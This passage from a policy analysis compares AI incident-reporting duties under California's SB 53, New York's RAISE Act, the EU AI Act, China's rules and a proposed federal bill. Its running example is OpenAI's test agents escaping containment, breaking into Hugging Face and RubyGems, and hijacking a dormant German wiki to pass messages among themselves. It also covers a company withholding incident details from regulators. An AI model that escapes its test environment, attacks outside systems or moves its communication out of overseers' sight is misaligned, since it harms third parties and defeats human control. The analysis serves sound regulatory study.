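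The breach would have fitted that list fairly well, since OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked for and the company's controls failed. Only the increase in risk would have been in serious dispute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. New York kept its shorter deadline but adopted California's definition.

### Reasons for a narrow law

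According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They limited two of the categories to events that cause death or injury. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential. The new text appeared six days before the hearing, and the committee warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

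Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error would be excessive. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain sensitive information from the state. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

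Most of these objections are about the burden of reporting. Lawmakers could have addressed them with longer deadlines, better security or smaller fines, and still have required reports of events that injured nobody.

The threat of a fine makes a clear definition of loss of control more important. Companies can easily recognize a death or an injury, but they may disagree about when they have lost control of a model. If an agent opens one forbidden web page and then returns to its task, some engineers would call that a loss of control and others a minor fault. A company facing a $1 million fine for each mistake might report hundreds of such events to be safe, and a small state office would have to read them all.

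Politics also explains much of the outcome. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". But a law that mostly requires reports only after deaths or injuries is a slow way to collect the kind of evidence Newsom wanted.

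Wiener's description of SB 53 was broader than the law's text. His press release on the California State Senate website gives "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents but doesn't mention that they must cause harm. Someone who read only the release would probably have expected the law to cover the Hugging Face breach.

### Attempts to change the definition

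Shortly after the breach, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. OpenAI had also asked for amendments to SB 53 in August.

GovAI published its proposals on September 18. The first two are to require reports of near misses and to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Requiring near-miss reports would make more difference in California, because SB 53 already applies to unreleased models and its reports must specify whether an incident involved internal use. The law did not cover the breach mainly because nobody died or was injured.

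GovAI also wants developers to write plans to fix the failures behind an incident. Regulators would check that the companies made the changes, and other developers would learn from them. SB 53's requirement to file a short report includes none of these steps.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of AI risks. Their candidates are events that are unexpected, indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but not necessary. They would keep today's narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

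A company would struggle to predict which events a regulator would consider "unexpected". Partly for this reason, one proposal would give regulators limited authority to refine the definition as they learn. They could also use that authority to drop types of incident they already understand well.

No California agency has this power. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that provision. The Department of Technology can now recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can make them. The department's task does not include the definition of an incident.

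SB 53 offers one indirect route to reporting failures of control that affect nobody outside the company. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer can then choose to follow that instead. The federal guidance of October 2026 covers these failures, so it might qualify. But few developers would have a reason to choose the stricter standard.

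In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect early choices, including how officials sort through incident information, to shape the state's approach for years. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will make some of those choices.

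None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the law's definition of a critical safety incident seems unchanged since then. California's legislative session ended on August 31, about six weeks after the breach became public, so legislators had little time to pass a new bill.

### California's suit against OpenAI

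On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 gave him little legal basis for the suit, because officials had already concluded that the breach was not reportable. Wiener's press release also states that the law creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

The suit relies on two older and more general areas of law, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarizes Guardian and BBC reports. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as health or safety. States have brought public nuisance claims against polluters and opioid manufacturers. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading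 the public about a dangerous product. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and order the company to change its practices.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous when it tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

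The complaint also shows how hard it is to investigate incidents when a developer has no duty to report them. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI and alleges that it received only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

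The number of such incidents is unclear. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report does not explain what the others were. Under SB 53, the number of escapes would matter less than whether any of them had injured someone.

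Other states have also used general powers. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The states told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it met their conditions, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month as part of an investigation under its consumer protection laws.

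If Bonta wins his lawsuit, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53's reporting rules don't require a company to fix anything after it files a report. But Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and a trial could take years.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all confirmed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. If every developer had to report such events, Bonta could have compared their records before deciding whom to sue. Instead, he had to start from an attack that was public because Hugging Face had detected it and OpenAI had admitted responsibility.

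## What must be reported under the EU AI Act

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to do so.

### Four outcomes that make an incident serious

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of four outcomes. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) sets them out:

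- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than California's in one important way, because a system can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone or destroying anything. For example, a hiring tool that discriminates against women could qualify under (c). But the outcome must have happened, so near misses are not covered.

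The Act leaves many of its terms undefined, so the Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to explain them. Under this guidance, a system directly causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, which is close to the AI Incident Database's test. A system indirectly causes harm if it leads to the harm through an intermediate step. For example, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers serious harm. The incident qualifies even though the doctor made the final decision.

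The draft guidance treats an AI system as the cause of an incident only when someone used it as intended or in a way its provider could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose a clinic used the same scan-reading software on photographs of moles, which its maker had no reason to expect, and missed a skin cancer. The patient would be as badly off as the one in the first case, but the event would probably not count as a serious incident. Foreseeable misuse does count, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

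An event also has to be severe enough to be reportable. The draft treats an illness that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. According to A&O Shearman's article of the same title, interference with fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and large-scale.

The condition on scale excludes a lot. In the draft's other example of an indirect cause, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses the loan. One refused loan meets the causal condition but presumably not the one on scale, while a scoring system that shut out everyone with names from a certain region would meet both.

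### Two duties and their deadlines

The Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. These providers must report incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They must report incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

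Many serious events fall under neither duty. In the earlier example, a heart patient ended up in hospital. The harm was serious enough to qualify, and the clinic's agent led to it at least indirectly. But appointment software is probably not high-risk, and the small firm that supplied it presumably does not provide a model with systemic risk, so nobody would have to report the event to a regulator under the AI Act.

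*Article 73* of the EU AI Act describes the reporting procedure for high-risk systems. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

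Article 55 is much shorter. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does set specific deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

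The deadlines below generally run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73, they can also run from when a deployer becomes aware of it, "where applicable".

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals' interests | 2 days | No separate deadline |
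| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day category is the Code's most significant addition, since Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. It covers cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of the company. If someone stole the weights of a signatory's best model, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office. California's law covers such a theft only if it results in injury or death.

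The Code also asks for far more information than California's "short and plain statement". A first report should give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Later reports add a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. The company sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. It must keep its records for at least five years.

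Near misses can therefore reach the AI Office only as background in a report of a serious incident, so a company with 500 near misses and no serious incident would have no report to include them in.

The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It also said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's lawyers doubt whether that principle will hold in practice.

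### What applies in late 2026

Only the duty on general-purpose models is clearly in operation, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The office can require a provider to reduce a risk, ask for a model's withdrawal or recall in serious cases, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its annual global turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models released before August 2, 2025 have a transitional period, so providers need to check which of their models the rules already cover.

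Article 73's status is less certain. When the Commission opened its consultation on the draft guidance, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. It invited comments until November 7, 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), but does not appear to have published a final version.

The timetable for high-risk systems has also changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2, 2027 as the date from which certain organisations must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. That duty was originally due to begin in August 2026, like Article 73. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and its published text still carries the 2026 date, but it can bind only providers of high-risk systems. If the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have also moved to the end of 2027, Article 73 applies to nobody until then.

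Providers of general-purpose models cannot simply apply the draft guidance in the meantime. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) presents it as guidance on Article 73, so the draft's readings of "serious" and "indirectly" do not settle what those words mean for a report under Article 55. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that each incident has one system and one cause. The Hugging Face breach, by contrast, involved hundreds of agents.

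### Military systems and sectors with their own rules

The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies place on the market for military, defence or national security purposes, as Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* explains. If a targeting system misidentified a bus and soldiers fired on it, the Act would not require the provider to report the deaths. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than the harm, so similar image-recognition software sold to a mountain rescue service would not be excluded.

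Article 73 also narrows the reporting duty for many systems that are already subject to older reporting rules. For these systems, the Act requires reports only of outcome (c), breaches of fundamental rights. This limit covers medical devices, including diagnostic tests, and many other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. A bank whose credit-scoring system caused serious financial damage might therefore report under financial rules alone, and have to file a separate AI Act report only if the system had also discriminated on a large scale.

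This makes sense, because a hospital supplier that has just learned of a death should not have to report it twice, to two authorities. But it leaves odd gaps for anyone who wants to use Article 73 reports to learn how AI harms people. Software that reads medical scans is normally a medical device, so even the draft's own example of a misread scan would usually be reported as a device failure. AI Act reports would include a diagnostic tool that works badly for one ethnic group but leave out one whose errors kill patients at random. A researcher would need both sets of reports, and would have to work out which device failures involved AI.

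### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both claims can be tested against the Act by asking whether OpenAI was a provider with a duty to report, whether the breach was a serious incident, and whether the exclusion for research and testing removes the duty.

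OpenAI was almost certainly such a provider. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* describes as a released product available in Europe. The research model behind most of the activity was never released, but an incident can qualify even if an AI system led to the harm only indirectly, so GPT-5.6 Sol did not have to cause most of the damage.

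It is harder to show that the break-in was a serious incident under Article 3(49). Nobody died or was injured. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. The break-in could count as harm to property, but the draft guidance sets a high threshold for that. Large-scale exposure of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has described such an exposure.

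The Code of Practice provides a much easier route, because a break-in at another company fits its category of serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 25, a deadline it seems to have met. According to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, and OpenAI went public on July 21. But the Code is voluntary, so a developer that had not signed it could argue that a cyberattack is not one of the four outcomes the Act lists.

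The main objection is that Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters concludes from this in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. He adds that the Article 55 duty applies to providers of models already on the market, and that the model in this case was unreleased.

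His argument works for the research model but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in July, testing it was not an activity "prior to" its release, so the exclusion would not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch have the stronger argument on this point, at least for signatories of the Code.

But the duty to report then depends on a detail of how OpenAI set up its test. If every agent had run on the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in, but OpenAI would have had a strong case for not reporting it. Küsters points out that the most demanding tests take place before release by definition. A rule that starts at release would therefore miss many of the incidents regulators most need to hear about. In aviation, he notes, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

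### Models that never reach the market

The Commission interprets its powers more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Code's reporting commitments also cover the whole lifecycle.

This would settle the matter for a model that the company eventually releases, but it would leave unclear when the duty to report begins. Suppose a model breaks out of a test in March and the company plans to release it in June. If the duty applies immediately, it covers a model that is not on the market and might never be released. If the duty begins only at release, the five-day deadline will have long passed. And if the incident alarms the company enough to cancel the release, it may never have to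 report.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, attributes the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Some of the Office's remedies would also achieve little, since a company can't recall a model it hasn't supplied to anyone.

Other lawyers think a model can come under the Act without being sold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways the Act could apply to internal use. Pistillo's employer, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. Apollo Research's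 *Internal Deployment EU AI Act* suggests the Act could also apply once people in the EU use the output of an internal system.

On that reading, the Act would cover a model that a company's engineers already use to write code, even if customers never get access to it, but not a model still in its first round of tests. OpenAI's research model seems closer to the second case. OpenAI could also cite Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, though it is debatable whether hacking tests at a commercial AI company count as scientific research.

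Another route would be to treat the escape as the end of the protected test. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real-world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the phrase suggests a trial planned for those conditions, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in a closed environment. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the Act needs an update for this situation. Küsters thinks the Commission could deal with it sooner by clarifying the Code or issuing guidance on Article 55.

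### Two incidents with no clear duty to report

OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that it interprets the duty narrowly. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

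If the researchers are right, the incident could be a cyberattack with a five-day reporting deadline, but on OpenAI's account there may have been nothing to report. The best evidence is presumably in OpenAI's logs. Soares says the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv is more cautious and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, largely to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report in which Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. But Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Both accounts appear to draw on the same Commission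 warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the report was about.

If OpenAI did file, Regnier would not say when. Outside researchers found the activity, and nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. The Next Web concludes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequence.

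OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission's AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk, which suggests that it had not received a report on each incident.

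## Who has to report, and the gap left by modified open-weight models

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, regulators knew which companies to ask. Finding the right person to ask is much harder when thousands of people have downloaded and altered a model. Laws base the duty to report on the computing power used to build a model, a company's revenue, or its role, such as selling a system or running a service. Most people who modify open-weight models meet none of these criteria.

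### Compute and revenue in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

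California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, even one with no revenue, according to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, mistakenly describes the law as covering only models from developers with at least $500 million in revenue, a threshold that applies only to some of the law's other duties. New York divides the duties in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois closely follows both states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

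| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| File a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight (New York) | Large frontier developers |
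| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) | Large frontier developers |

California and New York require frontier developers to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for a missing report only from a large frontier developer. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would break the law by hiding an incident but would face no fine under that law.

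The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. That test would have included laboratories with powerful models and few customers, which the governor's revenue test exempts from the heavier duties.

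Lawmakers deliberately set the compute threshold high. SB 53's findings describe a need to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the thresholds in New York's law likewise exclude smaller developers and businesses that only use AI.

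When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Few models are known to exceed it. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers keep their training compute secret.

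Some of the best-known open-weight models fall well short. Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest release of 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For models whose developers publish no figure, a common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens (fragments of text). For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

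That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer open-weight models may have come closer. Under the three state laws, neither the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 nor anyone who modifies it has to report incidents. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models without requiring them.

### Tiers in the federal bill

A bill in Congress would keep the compute threshold and add two tiers above it. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. The requirements would grow with the size of the developer, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. These are the tiers in the bill as introduced:

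| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework; annual independent audit; registration |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

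The middle tier would cover a laboratory with modest revenue and very high costs, which the states' $500 million test misses. But none of the tiers would cover a small firm that modifies someone else's model.

The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, including the three existing laws. States could still regulate deployers, so they could presumably require a hospital or bank to report what went wrong with an AI system it uses.

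In August, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law by early December.

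### China's duties on services and networks

In China, a company's role determines whether it must report. Under generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023, service providers must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report "illegal content" to the government, as Wei and Heim note. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China and set no compute or revenue threshold. A small company that ran a public chatbot on a modified copy of DeepSeek's model would have to report illegal content, but a factory that used the same copy only for its own staff would not.

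This covers far more organisations than the American laws do, but it serves a different purpose. Illegal content in China includes political speech that the government forbids. A chatbot's bad medical advice might not count as illegal content, even if it put someone in hospital.

Since November 2025, network operators in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours, or within one hour if the incident affects critical infrastructure. A network operator is an organisation that owns or manages a network or provides services over one. If AI agents broke into a Chinese company's servers, the company would have to report the attack even if it didn't know which model was responsible. The authorities would therefore learn of an attack by a modified open-weight model, though they might not learn that AI was involved.

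### The EU's one-third rule

The EU AI Act also assigns duties by role, so regulators need to know when someone who alters a model becomes its provider. The European Commission addressed this in guidelines it published in July 2025. If C is the compute that went into the original model and M is the compute that the modification takes, the modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model when:

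M > C / 3

The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, so it is not a rigid rule. A modifier that does not know C and cannot estimate it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it does not.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ have systemic risk, so this developer must report serious incidents. For anyone who modifies the model, the line is a third of 3 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁵. The software firm that supplied the clinic's appointment agent might use 10²² operations to train its copy on appointment letters:

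10²⁵ / 10²² = 1,000

The firm's modification uses about a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, but it is still fairly substantial. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the work takes about 7,000 chip-hours and costs about $17,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. A modification that reached the threshold would cost about $17 million. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify.

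The rule spares small firms a lot of unnecessary work. A firm that became the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to evaluate it, secure it and report its incidents, even if the firm had only taught the model the style of a clinic's letters, which is unlikely to create a new systemic risk. But the amount of compute used in training doesn't show how much the model's behavior changed, and a short round of training that removes a model's refusals can matter more than a long one that teaches it a new language.

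A modifier can still acquire duties by building its copy into a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. It then becomes the provider of that system and will have to report serious incidents once Article 73 applies to it. The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk, in which case neither duty would apply.

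### Whether California's count would reach the same firm

California's compute threshold is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. A model's total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. This might seem to catch modifiers that the EU's rule misses, because it adds their compute to the original developer's.

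It makes no difference to the firm in the example, because its copy's total of 3.001 × 10²⁵ operations is less than a third of California's threshold.

The count could matter if the original model was larger. Suppose its training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the firm again added 10²². The copy would be a frontier model, but the firm would be a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The firm used a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the most natural reading is that it has no duty to report.

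A broader reading is possible, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the count that includes the original training run. But that reading would require anyone who adapted such a model, even slightly, to publish a transparency report, which is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' wish to spare smaller companies. New York uses the same wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers there. That list does not include retraining a model, so it remains slightly unclear whether a company that does so is a frontier developer.

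The cumulative count is mainly useful against developers that split their own training into stages. If a company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and later added 5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier developer.

If two companies each do part of the training, the result can meet the definition of a frontier model without either company meeting the definition of a frontier developer. One company might release a model just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another might add 2 × 10²⁴. The total would exceed 10²⁶, but neither company would have used that much itself. The table compares this case with others, using the natural reading of California's law.

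| Original model | Someone else's modification | Provider under the EU rule? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | No | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²² | No | No |

California once considered a separate threshold for developers who modify existing models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. The firm in the example would have fallen below that threshold by a factor of 3,000.

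The original developer might still have to report incidents involving a modified copy of its model. New York requires reports of critical safety incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul wrote when she signed the RAISE Act that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. This implies that such incidents can be reportable, but the reporting section of the amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not mention modified copies.

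The definition of a critical safety incident also fits modified copies poorly. Anyone may alter an open-weight model, so an alteration is hardly "unauthorized", and a copy on someone else's computer has no developer controls to subvert.

### What the original developer cannot see

A company that runs its own model can keep a record of every request and link it to an account. Anthropic used records like these to search its old tests after the Hugging Face breach. People download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so the developer has no logs to search or accounts to suspend.

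Safeguards don't necessarily come with the files either. Filters on a company's servers stay there, and users can leave out a filter that the developer publishes as a separate program. The refusals a developer trains into the model do come with it, but further training can remove them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, published in 2025, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested 20 language models that people had modified in this way. On average they complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with about 19% for unmodified models.

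It can also be hard to tell where a copy came from. A patient or a fraud victim sees an app or a message rather than the model behind it. Whoever built the app may have renamed the model, compressed it to run on cheaper hardware or merged it with others. Investigators who obtain the model's files can compare its parameters with those of known models. If they have only its output, they may have to guess. Asking the model who made it isn't a reliable test, because models sometimes name the wrong company.

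So the original developer might be legally responsible for reporting an incident and still never hear of it. The people who do see it, such as the clinic's staff, usually have no duty to tell anyone.

### How many modified copies exist and what they do

Nobody has a full count of modified copies. The Chinese company Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 models from its Qwen family alone. Many of those are probably compressed or converted versions that behave much like the original, and the figure leaves out unpublished copies held by companies or individuals.

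Sokhansanj looked specifically for copies with weakened safeguards and found 8,608 repositories. A few publishers accounted for most of the downloads. This suggests that a hosting site could learn a lot by watching their accounts, at least until those publishers moved elsewhere.

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries on which people were running open-weight models themselves, using a program called Ollama. The computers were reachable from the open internet, and most owners had probably exposed them by mistake. The count would not include computers behind a firewall, and it does not show what people used the models for.

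The best evidence of harm concerns image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many were evidently intended for making sexual images without consent. These figures don't measure how many people were harmed, because one user might never open a downloaded file while another might make hundreds of pictures with it.

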